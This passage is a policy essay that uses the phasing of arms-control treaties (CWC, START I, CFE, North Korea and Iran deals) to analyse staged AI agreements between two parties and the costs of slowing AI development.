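The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for destroying stockpiles explicitly cite the members' interest in "undiminished security during the destruction period" (*A. Declarations*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention). The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft in NATO and the Warsaw Pact, similarly includes one set of regional limits to protect each member's security "at any stage" (FCDO 1993, the British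 government's copy).

### Three schedules

START I limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The US State Department's *START Treaty* describes its phases. Each deadline below is counted from the date its treaty entered into force.

| Treaty | What the schedule covers | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Share of the most dangerous chemical weapons destroyed | 1% by year 3 | 20% by year 5 | 45% by year 7 | 100% by year 10 |
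| START I | Most warheads each side may keep | 9,150 by month 36 | 7,950 by month 60 | 6,000 by month 84 | – |
| CFE | Share of required cuts completed | 25% by month 16 | 60% by month 28 | 100% by month 40 | – |

START I also lowered the ceiling on missiles and bombers in three phases, to 2,100, then 1,900, then 1,600.

In the Chemical Weapons Convention, the instalments are 1, 19, 25 and 55 percent of the stockpile. In the CFE treaty they are 25, 35 and 40 percent of the required cuts. Both schedules start small and grow, whereas shrinking instalments would best protect A and B against a default near the end. According to the convention's rules, the slow start is meant to build confidence early and let states gain experience in destroying the weapons. But it leaves each side with the most at risk in the final phase.

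### The largest gap START I allowed

In September 1990 the United States had 10,563 warheads under the treaty's counting rules and the Soviet Union had 10,271, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*. The table shows the gap in each case if both sides kept to the schedule for a time, then one stopped and the other completed the next phase before reacting. In the first and last rows the United States is the side that stops, because it began with more.

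| When one side stops | Warheads of the side that stops | Warheads of the side that continues | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before phase 1 | 10,563 | 9,150 | 1,413 | 1.15 |
| After phase 1 | 9,150 | 7,950 | 1,200 | 1.15 |
| After phase 2 | 7,950 | 6,000 | 1,950 | 1.33 |
| At the start, with no interim ceilings | 10,563 | 6,000 | 4,563 | 1.76 |

The phases cut the largest possible gap from 4,563 warheads to 1,950. Three equal cuts would have reduced it further, to 1,521. But the protection depends on each side checking the other's cuts before continuing its own. If one side stopped after phase 1 and the other completed every phase without noticing, the gap would be 3,150.

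The side that fell behind would still have had 6,000 warheads, probably more than enough to retaliate. No phase threatened either country's ability to deter an attack, which made a temporary gap easier to accept. The counts are also approximate, because a bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it could carry.

For A and B, an instalment is likewise safe if the side that moved first can still protect itself. Dividing the total transfer into equal instalments would not guarantee that.

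### Rules that keep the gap small

Requiring each side to destroy an equal percentage of its stockpile is the simplest safeguard, but it preserves any proportional advantage one side already has. Russia declared about 40,000 tons of chemical weapons and the United States about 28,000, according to *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014). If both had destroyed 45 percent at the same time, Russia would have had 22,000 tons left and the United States 15,400. The difference would have shrunk from 12,000 tons to 6,600, but Russia would still have had 1.43 times as much as the United States.

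The CFE treaty instead applied its percentages to each state's excess over its final ceiling. The two alliances had equal final ceilings, such as 20,000 tanks each, so the side with more weapons had to cut more in every phase. An analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists put the required cuts at more than 34,600 weapons for the Warsaw Pact and about 3,700 for NATO. A quarter of those cuts is about 8,650 weapons for the Warsaw Pact and 925 for NATO. NATO, the weaker side, therefore risked little by keeping to the schedule. If A and B wanted to move from unequal to equal control of chips, this formula would suit them better than cutting each stock by the same percentage.

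START I used interim ceilings, which limit what each side may have on a given date, however much it started with. The CFE treaty had none. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI*, the treaty's numerical limits took effect only after 40 months, and until then states had to meet only the percentage targets.

Percentage cuts also need a baseline that states cannot manipulate. A CFE state had to calculate its cuts from its holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever were greater, so it could not lower its obligation by moving weapons away between the two dates. Each state could carry out reductions at no more than two sites at once for the first 120 days, and at no more than 20 after that. This gave inspectors time to check the declared holdings before most of the reductions took place. No state could refuse an inspection of its reductions.

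The Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to check declared stocks promptly and seal them where necessary. Each year, a state must submit a destruction plan at least 60 days in advance and, within 60 days after the year ends, report what it destroyed.

But the deadlines in all three schedules follow the calendar, so a state whose rival falls behind still has to meet its own next target. It can complain or, as a last resort, withdraw, which the chemical convention allows on 90 days' notice. A and B could instead make each side's next phase depend on the other's progress, but then a minor delay by one side could stop both.

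The order in which states give up different weapons also matters. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states must destroy less dangerous chemicals and unfilled munitions within five years, in equal annual amounts, but have ten years to destroy the most dangerous class, which includes sarin and VX. States can therefore keep their most valuable weapons until they have seen the process work, but the temptation to stop is also greatest at the end.

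The Soviet Union accepted the opposite approach for its SS-18, a heavy missile that counted as ten warheads. In a letter accompanying START I, it agreed to eliminate 22 SS-18 launchers every year for seven years, according to PNND, a network of legislators who work on nuclear disarmament. This halved the force from 308 to 154, and the United States did not have to wait until the end for the cuts it cared about most.

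### What the parties completed, and how late

Early reductions under START I ran ahead of schedule. By 1996 the United States had 1,607 missiles and bombers and the former Soviet states had 1,760, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*. Both totals were already below the ceiling of 1,900 that would apply from December 1999. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dates full implementation to 2001, the year of the final deadline.

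Partway through the reductions, the two sides were still 1,155 warheads apart. In July 2001 the United States had 7,013 and Russia 5,858. Russia was already below the final ceiling, while the United States had five months to cut just over 1,000 more. Russia had 166 SS-18s left, close to the number that would remain if it had eliminated 22 a year.

The treaty also survived the breakup of the Soviet Union, which came five months after signing and left strategic nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All four joined the treaty through a protocol in May 1992, and the other three sent their warheads to Russia. An agreement over a shared AI could face the same problem if a principal split up or merged with another, so it should specify who would inherit each duty and share of control.

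The CFE cuts also moved quickly. By the end of March 1995, less than eight months before the final deadline, NATO countries had made 90 percent of their required reductions and the eastern group 70 percent, according to IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. The second phase required 60 percent. But Germany had met a substantial part of its obligation by selling or giving weapons to NATO allies. A limit on B's chips would be similarly weak if B could pass them to a friendly state outside the agreement.

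Destruction of chemical weapons fell far behind schedule. Russia finished destroying the first 1 percent of its stockpile in April 2003, three years late, according to the Arms Control Association's *New U.S., Russian Chemical Destruction Deadlines Approved*. That year the convention's members postponed Russia's 20 percent deadline by five years, to April 2007, and the American 45 percent deadline from April 2004 to December 2007. They also agreed in principle to postpone Russia's remaining deadlines. Under the conditions in OPCW's *Extension of the Intermediate and Final Deadlines* (2003), Russia had to report regularly on its plans, with supporting documents, and the OPCW's director-general had to report on Russia's progress.

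The rules allow extensions, but postponing one interim deadline does not by itself postpone the next, and no state may take longer than 15 years in total. For the United States and Russia, that limit fell in April 2012, and both missed it. At the end of 2011, the United States had destroyed 90 percent of its stock and Russia 60 percent.

By then Russia had about 16,000 tons left and the United States about 3,000, a far larger gap than the schedule's designers could have intended. The United States had been ahead from the start, having destroyed more than 15 percent of its stock before Russia destroyed any, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Miss CWC Deadline*. It carried on destroying its weapons anyway. Both countries had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so probably neither saw the other's ageing chemical stockpile as a serious threat. The convention is therefore weak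 evidence that phasing can hold together a bargain in which the gap matters.

The causes of delay were also fairly easy to see. Russia lacked money and working destruction plants, and the American programme had political, technical and management problems. Other governments helped to pay, and in 2002 the G8 countries promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for a disarmament programme that included chemical weapons. In Dong's model, by contrast, a rival becomes dangerous when it cannot tell an accidental delay from a deliberate one.

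In December 2011 the members agreed on special arrangements for the remaining stocks instead of using the convention's penalties. Iran objected that the decision did not recognise the failure as non-compliance or set a strict time limit. The lenient approach kept both countries in the process, but it showed that a large state could miss the final deadline without punishment.

The United States destroyed the last declared chemical weapons stockpile on 7 July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline and 11 years after the extended one. OPCW (2023) had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes. That total includes only declared stocks. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside the convention, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* notes accusations that Russia and Syria kept secret stocks.

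### North Korea: a freeze in return for reactors

When both sides destroy the same kind of weapon, they can compare their progress directly. The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea allowed no such comparison. North Korea agreed to freeze and later dismantle reactors that could produce plutonium for weapons. In return, a US-led consortium would supply fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons. The terms and outcomes below come mainly from the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

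| Step | When it was due | How easily a party could undo or stop it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its reactors and reprocessing plant | At the start | Easily, by restarting them | Held until December 2002 |
| The consortium supplies 500,000 tons of oil a year | Every year until the first new reactor is ready | It could stop, but not recover oil already used | Stopped in November 2002 |
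| North Korea accepts full inspections | After much of the reactor project is complete, but before key nuclear parts arrive | It could expel inspectors, but not erase what they had learned | Never happened |
| North Korea's spent fuel leaves the country | As nuclear parts for the first new reactor arrive | With difficulty | Never happened |
| The consortium completes the first reactor | 2003 | With difficulty | Abandoned in 2006 |
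| North Korea dismantles its old reactors | Before the second new reactor is complete | Only by rebuilding them | Never happened |

The easily reversible steps came before the lasting ones. That protected both sides from giving up too much too early, but it also left either side able to return close to its starting position after eight years. North Korea announced in December 2002 that it would restart its facilities, and it expelled the inspectors by the end of the month. The 8,000 spent fuel rods were still in the country, and by April 2003 North Korea claimed to have nearly finished extracting their plutonium (Congressional Research Service, 2003).

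The schedule also left each side waiting for the other. Inspectors needed three to four years to finish their work, so the United States wanted them to start early. North Korea did not have to admit them fully until much of the reactor project was complete. That project was years behind. Workers did not pour the first concrete until August 2002, and the first reactor would not have run before 2008.

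One explanation for the collapse is that North Korea never intended to give up its weapons. In 2002 the United States accused it of a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb, and North Korea later admitted to having one. According to NTI's *US-DPRK Agreed Framework*, American intelligence had already judged in a March 1995 report that North Korea would allow dismantlement only if it had secretly developed another source of bomb material.

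The rival explanation gives American conduct a larger role. Congress cut funding for the oil after North Korea tested a missile in 1998, and North Korea repeatedly complained that the oil and reactors were late and that sanctions continued. Some officials in the Bush administration also wanted to end the agreement. John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state, later called the enrichment intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for".

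The 1995 forecast came before most of the delays, which is evidence against the idea that delay alone drove North Korea to cheat. But it cannot show what North Korea would have done if the reactors had arrived on time. Both explanations may be partly right, since a government that doubts it will ever receive its reward has more reason to keep an alternative.

The freeze still had value while it lasted. Thomas Hubbard, a former US ambassador to South Korea, concluded in 2003 that without the freeze North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons. Removing the fuel rods early would have slowed the later breakout, but North Korea would have wanted something more durable than oil in exchange.

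### Iran: lasting cuts in return for sanctions relief

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran put more of the physical work first. Iran shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium, removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. International inspectors confirmed these steps before the main sanctions relief began in January 2016.

This order solved one problem of the Agreed Framework but left the two sides' concessions unequal in a different way. The United States could restore sanctions by government decision, while Iran needed time to replace the uranium it had shipped out. Iran also received much of its reward slowly, because foreign companies hesitated to make long-term investments that renewed sanctions could ruin. American critics thought the imbalance favored Iran, which could keep the money it received while major limits on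 its enrichment would expire after 10 to 15 years.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions that year. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, against the 3.67 percent the deal allowed. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined the bombing nine days later, as Scher and colleagues recount.

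Defenders of the deal blame the American withdrawal, since inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Critics argue that the terms were unsound from the start, because the limits would expire and the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. The expiry dates resemble the foreseeable power shift that threatens A and B. But Britain, France and Germany faced the same dates and stayed, so the United States must have left for other reasons too, including a change of president.

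It would be risky for A and B to trade something one party can restore with a signature for something the other would need years to rebuild. B could ask A to place a deposit with a third party before B gives up any chips, so that A would also suffer a lasting loss if it left the agreement.

### Warheads, chips and models

Chips fit a phased schedule much better than models do. Inspectors can count chips, and a party that destroys one has to obtain another to replace it. The chemical convention defines destruction as an essentially irreversible process, and crushing a chip would meet that standard. Deleting a model would not, because its owner could keep a copy on a few storage drives. A schedule for deleting a dangerous model in stages would therefore give A and B little protection, and they would do better to agree on custody before training it. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model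 is dangerous merely to run, an agreement has to control its use as well as the training of new models.

Computing power can also grow during a phase, whereas a START party that stopped cutting would have kept the same number of warheads. Suppose A and B start with equal stocks of chips, and A holds its stock steady while B's doubles every six months, the rate in Gan's model. B would reach START I's worst ratio, 1.33, in about two and a half months. By the end of one of the treaty's 24-month phases, B would have 16 times as many chips as A. An AI agreement therefore needs a limit on new chips from the first day and much more frequent checks.

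An AI agreement could adapt START I's counting rules to catch such growth early. A new missile silo began to count once builders had finished pouring its concrete, or 12 months after they began digging, whichever came first. A similar rule could count a data centre against B's limit before the centre opened. The treaty also assigned a new type of missile at least as many warheads as it had carried in flight tests, even if it normally carried fewer. An AI agreement could likewise count a data centre by the largest training run it could support, whatever the owner said the centre was used for.

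These rules would measure computing power better than capability, which also rises as methods improve. Suppose a treaty cut the permitted size of training runs by 43 percent over seven years, the same percentage that START I required the United States to cut from its warheads. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the largest permitted run would still have about 1,200 times as much effective computing power at the end as at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, on its own reduced the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of about seven.

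A fixed ceiling would therefore loosen over time even if everyone obeyed it. Besides its ban on research, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let a technical body revise the thresholds, subject to a veto by its governing council. A and B would need a similar power to revise their limits, but each revision could reopen the bargain.

Scher and colleagues also sketch a hypothetical staged path to their treaty. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and limited reports on chips. They would then exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify them only after that. These early disclosures would establish a baseline before the main cuts, as the CFE treaty's first 120 days did.

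Their draft sets stricter terms for withdrawal than most treaties do. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large groups of chips. North Korea's departure from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how weak a notice period can be by itself. The treaty required three months, but North Korea gave one day's notice in January 2003, arguing that it had already served the rest in 1993 before suspending an earlier withdrawal. Scher and colleagues mention a firmer option, in which each side could permanently shut down the other's chips. A state that left could then lose its chips immediately, but either side could also use the shutdown against a partner that had complied.

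## What slowing down costs, and who bears it

Unlike destroying chemical weapons, which a state hopes never to use, slowing AI delays medicines, growth and services that people want. It also gives whoever sets the pace power over everyone else, and it may shift computing power from customers to safety research and let rivals outside the agreement catch up. These four main drawbacks fall on different people, so A and B could agree on their total size and still disagree about how slowly to go.

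### What a later arrival costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and people alive now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left on average. Launching it today would therefore raise average life expectancy unless it had more than about a 97 percent chance of killing everyone.

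That figure compares launching now with never launching. If safety research lowers the risk over time, some delay is often better. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. The best delay is shorter when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low enough to launch, and also when progress is very slow, because waiting then does little to reduce the risk.

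Bostrom also considers a version in which safety research goes fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. In that case, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. This would suit A and B badly, because the power shift would come early and all at once, and the pause would begin when one of them might already hold a system it could use against the other.

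In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, but that adopting it carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The largest risk worth taking depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with γ. At γ = 1, a 10 percent rise in income is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. At γ = 2 or 3, extra income loses value much faster, and even infinite income would improve life by only a limited amount.

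| γ | Largest acceptable risk with 10 percent growth | If AI also halves the death rate | With infinite income at once, but no longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Longer lives make a large difference because they offset the risk of death directly, whereas income soon stops adding much.

In a simpler version of Jones's model, the danger lasts as long as people use the AI. If the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year and γ is 1, it is best to use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it is best to use it for 4.5 years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the risk is 2 percent a year, it is best not to use the AI at all.

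The table shows how much a year's delay must reduce the risk that AI kills everyone for the delay to be worthwhile under each of the two models, starting from a 5 percent risk. The figures follow from the models' formulas, though neither author reports them.

| What AI brings if it goes well | Smallest worthwhile cut in a 5 percent risk |
|---|---|
| 10 percent growth, with γ = 2 | 0.1 percentage points |
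| 10 percent growth, with γ = 1 | 0.6 |
| 10 percent growth and half the death rate, with γ = 2 | 0.6 |
| Lives of 1,400 years, if 2.5 percent of people die in each year of delay | 2.3 |
| Lives of 1,400 years, if 0.75 percent die in each year of delay | 0.6 |

Bostrom's model uses an annual death rate of 2.5 percent, chosen so that people live 40 more years on average. But the actual 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, because most people are far from old age. The model therefore overstates the number of deaths during a delay of a year or two by a factor of three or more.

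Most of these thresholds are low compared with the reduction in risk that some people expect from a delay. In the AI Futures Project's example, a more careful regime cuts the risk of losing control of AI from 75 to 40 percent. If a year's pause could achieve that cut, it would be worthwhile even in Bostrom's model, which requires a cut of only about 0.6 percentage points when the risk is 75 percent. Much of the disagreement about delay therefore concerns how dangerous AI is and how quickly research can make it safer.

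Both models also rest on debatable moral assumptions. Jones points out that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. By the same reasoning, it would be worth killing 97 percent of people today so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise slightly, but almost everyone would reject that trade.

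Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations, and he cautions in a forum version of the paper that a full judgement would have to weigh other factors. In earlier work he showed that even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely. In Jones's model, giving future people more weight moves the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only raises incomes. If AI also lengthens lives and the future is barely discounted, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. Häggström finds the case for hurrying abhorrent in present circumstances.

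Delay does the most harm to people who are old, ill or poor. An old person may die before the arrival of a cure that a healthy 20-year-old can wait for. Jones's model gives a similar result for income. At γ = 2, an average American values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, but someone with half as much to spend values it at only 2.5 times their own. If AI brought 10 percent growth at a 2 percent yearly risk, the average American would refuse it and the poorer person would accept. If B is much poorer than A, B's people may therefore want to go faster even when both sides agree about the danger.

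### Buying safety without slowing down

Reallocating compute can provide part of the safety that people hope to gain from a slowdown. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that initially gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. As in Gan's earlier scenario, the climb takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

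If customers gave up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in those 18 months, or about two months' worth, at a constant rate, safety research's share of compute would rise to nearly 15 percent and customers' share would fall to about 35 percent. Doing more of the safety research early works better, because early findings reduce all the later risk, and compute is more useful to customers later, when the models are better. With that timing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it starts lower. Capability research keeps its half of the compute, so every new capability still arrives on the same date.

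Gan tests other rules that also take compute from capability research. For the same loss of services, the best of them lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. Taking compute from research gives safety work more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that research will free up when the climb ends.

Taking compute for the extra safety work from customers is therefore better than taking it from capability research only if customers can use most of the compute that becomes free after the climb. Some should come from research instead if customers' share after the climb would be below about 64 percent, or if research uses more than about 64 percent of compute at the start, since a cut to research then causes less delay. According to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying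 customers. If that company is typical, capability research should give up some compute for safety work, and some delay would be worth accepting.

The drop in risk from 75 to 51 percent depends on how productive safety research is. Gan set its productivity so that a 12-month pause would produce the AI Futures Project's cut from 75 to 40 percent. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive, slowing capability research would by itself raise the risk, because the dangerous period would last longer and researchers would learn little from the extra time. The model also assumes that a regulator can tell safety research from capability research.

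This lets A and B make the shared AI safer without delaying its capability gains. But it doesn't smooth the power shift. B gains the same strength on the same dates, so a single jump that would have broken the bargain would still break it.

Shared safety work could help stabilize the bargain if a party that left lost the benefit of that work. Suppose A faced a 51 percent risk of catastrophe inside the bargain and 75 percent outside. Leaving would cut A's chance of surviving to enjoy what it had seized from 49 to 25 percent, roughly halving the value of leaving. But A could keep what it had already learned, so this penalty would probably shrink as the research progressed.

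Other forms of pacing give customers more compute. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argue that limiting automated AI research need not slow innovation overall. Companies could move staff and chips to spreading existing AI through the economy, where it could speed up invention in other fields. They could also work on defences against cyber attacks and engineered viruses. If this worked, the public would lose less from a slowdown at the frontier than Bostrom's and Jones's models imply, since those models include no benefits from advanced AI until its launch. But Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would quickly lower death rates, because new medicines need long trials and then time to reach most of the world.

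### How much slowing the American lead can absorb

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026), Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and argues that the United States can do it without losing its lead over China. Parrack's reason is that the main US advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than models that are a few months ahead.

Estimates of the American compute advantage over China vary. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States a 77 percent share and China 12 percent, a little over six to one. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) estimates the ratio at roughly seven to one and the American lead in models at six to nine months. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the compute ratio at ten to one.

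A lead in compute gives a smaller lead in research speed, because each additional chip speeds up research less than the one before. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The American company could therefore slow its research by almost half before the Chinese company began to gain on it.

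That is enough for some pacing rules but not others. The two figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If a company that now uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research were capped at 15 percent, it would work about nine tenths as fast as its Chinese counterpart. If it had to go from 50 percent to 5, it would work about 60 percent as fast as the Chinese company and lose a lead of six to nine months in roughly 15 to 22 months. These estimates assume the Chinese company doesn't slow down. They also leave out its gains from copying American work and the advantage the American company gets from using better models in its research.

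Parrack adds that a steadier pace might not slow progress overall if it prevented setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Parrack's claim is plausible for a mild slowdown, but avoiding a few such setbacks could not make up for a cap that delays progress by most of a year. The point about security seems stronger. A lead is worth little if spies can steal the models and methods behind it, and pacing would give American companies time to protect them.

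Parrack's essay raises three objections to its own argument:

- *China might pool its compute when the US can't.* Suppose China gave all its chips to one project, and the largest American company had a quarter of the American total. A nine-to-one advantage would become 2.25 to one, enough for research only about 1.5 times as fast. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals, and that China already had enough chips to match a leading American cluster of about 100,000. It expects a single frontier model to need millions by 2030 if current trends continue, which would make pooling harder.
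- *Export controls on chips might fail.* Anthropic describes a future in which the US leaves loopholes in its controls and Chinese companies catch up by 2028. If China's stock of chips doubled every six months and America's every year, a nine-to-one advantage would disappear in a little over three years. The US would then have to speed up or find another way to limit China's chips.
- *The US might lose its lead by accident.* Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who says such a lead might never be recoverable. During the Cold War, a country that fell behind in missiles could build more of them. With AI, the leader's better models would keep producing still better ones.

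Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that people assert the danger of a Chinese lead more often than they demonstrate it. He says they rarely explain which capabilities China would lead in, for how long, or how a slightly better model would overcome differences in manufacturing, energy and alliances. He thinks the US should keep enough strength to defend itself, but that this doesn't require staying ahead in everything.

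If Brose is right, China has just as much reason to fear an American lead. Each side would then expect the other to make a decisive jump, which is when a bargain is hardest to keep. His argument gives the US a good reason not to slow down much on its own, but also a reason to seek an agreement that covers both countries.

The US can tolerate Parrack's plan partly because it keeps China weak. If China put half its compute into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much compute left as China to run AI workers in its economy and armed forces. China might then see the slowdown in research as cover for a faster shift in power toward the US. A pacing agreement that China could accept would probably have to limit how both sides use the compute they move out of research.

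### Who gains by setting the pace

A slowdown also affects competition between companies. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports that critics fear a slowdown among the largest companies would consolidate their power just as others are trying to catch up. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests a commercial motive for slowing down, since spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may not be the best way to sell AI.

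Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the leading companies write the rules. He believes Dario Amodei's concern about AI is genuine, but argues that every proposal in Amodei's September essay benefits Anthropic. For example, one would have the government require other companies to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also expects evaluators who work inside the companies to become dependent on them. They would either earn industry salaries from the same funders or earn much less and hope for a job at the company they inspect. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. Bank supervisors, by contrast, are backed by the threat of government penalties.

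Karpf does want AI to slow down. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he proposes making companies liable when their products hack websites, and enforcing the rules strictly enough that companies slow down to avoid ruinous fines. Liability would leave the companies less control over the pace, but A and B could not plan around that pace, because each company would decide how much risk of a fine to accept.

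Fist and Khan point out that fast progress also concentrates power, because the same head start gives the leading companies a larger capability lead over the public when models improve faster. A ten-week head start amounts to less than three points on the Epoch index at the recent rate of progress, but would amount to more than 13 if progress were five times as fast. A slowdown can therefore reduce the leading companies' advantage over the public even if it protects them from competitors.

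Whether a slowdown protects the leading AI companies from competitors depends on the rule. A ceiling on capability holds back only the companies that have reached it, so the others can catch up. A percentage cap on research compute preserves the leaders' proportional advantage, but the same absolute limit for every company would let smaller ones close the gap. Costly tests and audits would favor large companies unless small ones were exempt or got help paying for them.

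Freezing A's advantage over B would remove the power shift between them, and B could ask for compensation for giving up its rise. A small company or a third country outside the bargain might also lose its chance to catch up, but A and B would have no need to compensate it.

### When another year stops paying

A simple example shows how A and B might weigh these costs. All its inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real AI agreement. The unit is one year of the shared AI's benefit:

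- Without any delay, the bargain has a 40 percent chance of breaking down.
- That chance halves with every five years of delay.
- A breakdown costs 10 units.
- Each year of delay costs 0.2 units, which covers later benefits, lost services and any ground lost to outsiders.

The first year of delay cuts the chance of a breakdown from 40 to about 35 percent. That saves 0.52 units and gives up 0.2, so it is worthwhile. Each further year saves less. The seventh saves 0.23 and the eighth just under 0.20, so A and B should stop after seven.

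| Change to the example | Years of delay worth paying for | Remaining chance of breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 15% |
| A breakdown costs 20 units | 12 | 8% |
| A breakdown costs 2 units | 0 | 40% |
| Each year of delay costs 0.4 units | 2 | 30% |
| The chance of breakdown starts at 20% | 2 | 15% |
| The chance halves every 2 years | 6 | 5% |
| The chance halves every 10 years | 5 | 28% |
| The chance halves every 20 years | 0 | 40% |

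Whether delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how much a breakdown would do harm. In the earlier example, where each side loses 0.05 a year, a breakdown causes a loss of two units, which is too small to justify any delay. Pacing is easier to justify if a breakdown could lead to war or a reckless race.

As in Bostrom's model, the best delay is shorter when the danger falls quickly or slowly than when it falls at a moderate rate. If it falls slowly, shrinking the power shift or making leaving less attractive would serve A and B better than waiting.

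The yearly loss from delay should include risks that build up during the delay. A 2 percent chance each year of a breakdown from some unrelated crisis adds 0.2 units, which doubles the yearly loss, so only two years of delay are worthwhile.

The example also assumes that every year of delay helps a little, but in the strict bargaining model a slightly slower shift can lead to breakdown as surely as a sudden one. Suppose the chance of breakdown stayed at 40 percent for any delay under 24 years, then fell to zero. Waiting 24 years would lose 4.8 units to save 4, so A and B should not delay. The laboratory experiments give some support to the assumption that the risk falls gradually, because fighting became gradually less common as the gains from it shrank.

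A and B may also disagree about how long to delay. Suppose each would lose 5 units in a breakdown, but B bears three quarters of the cost of delay because it is poorer and has to postpone its rise. If each considered only its own costs, A would want 12 years of delay and B would want four. If A paid B 0.05 units for each year of delay, they would bear the cost equally and both would choose seven years.
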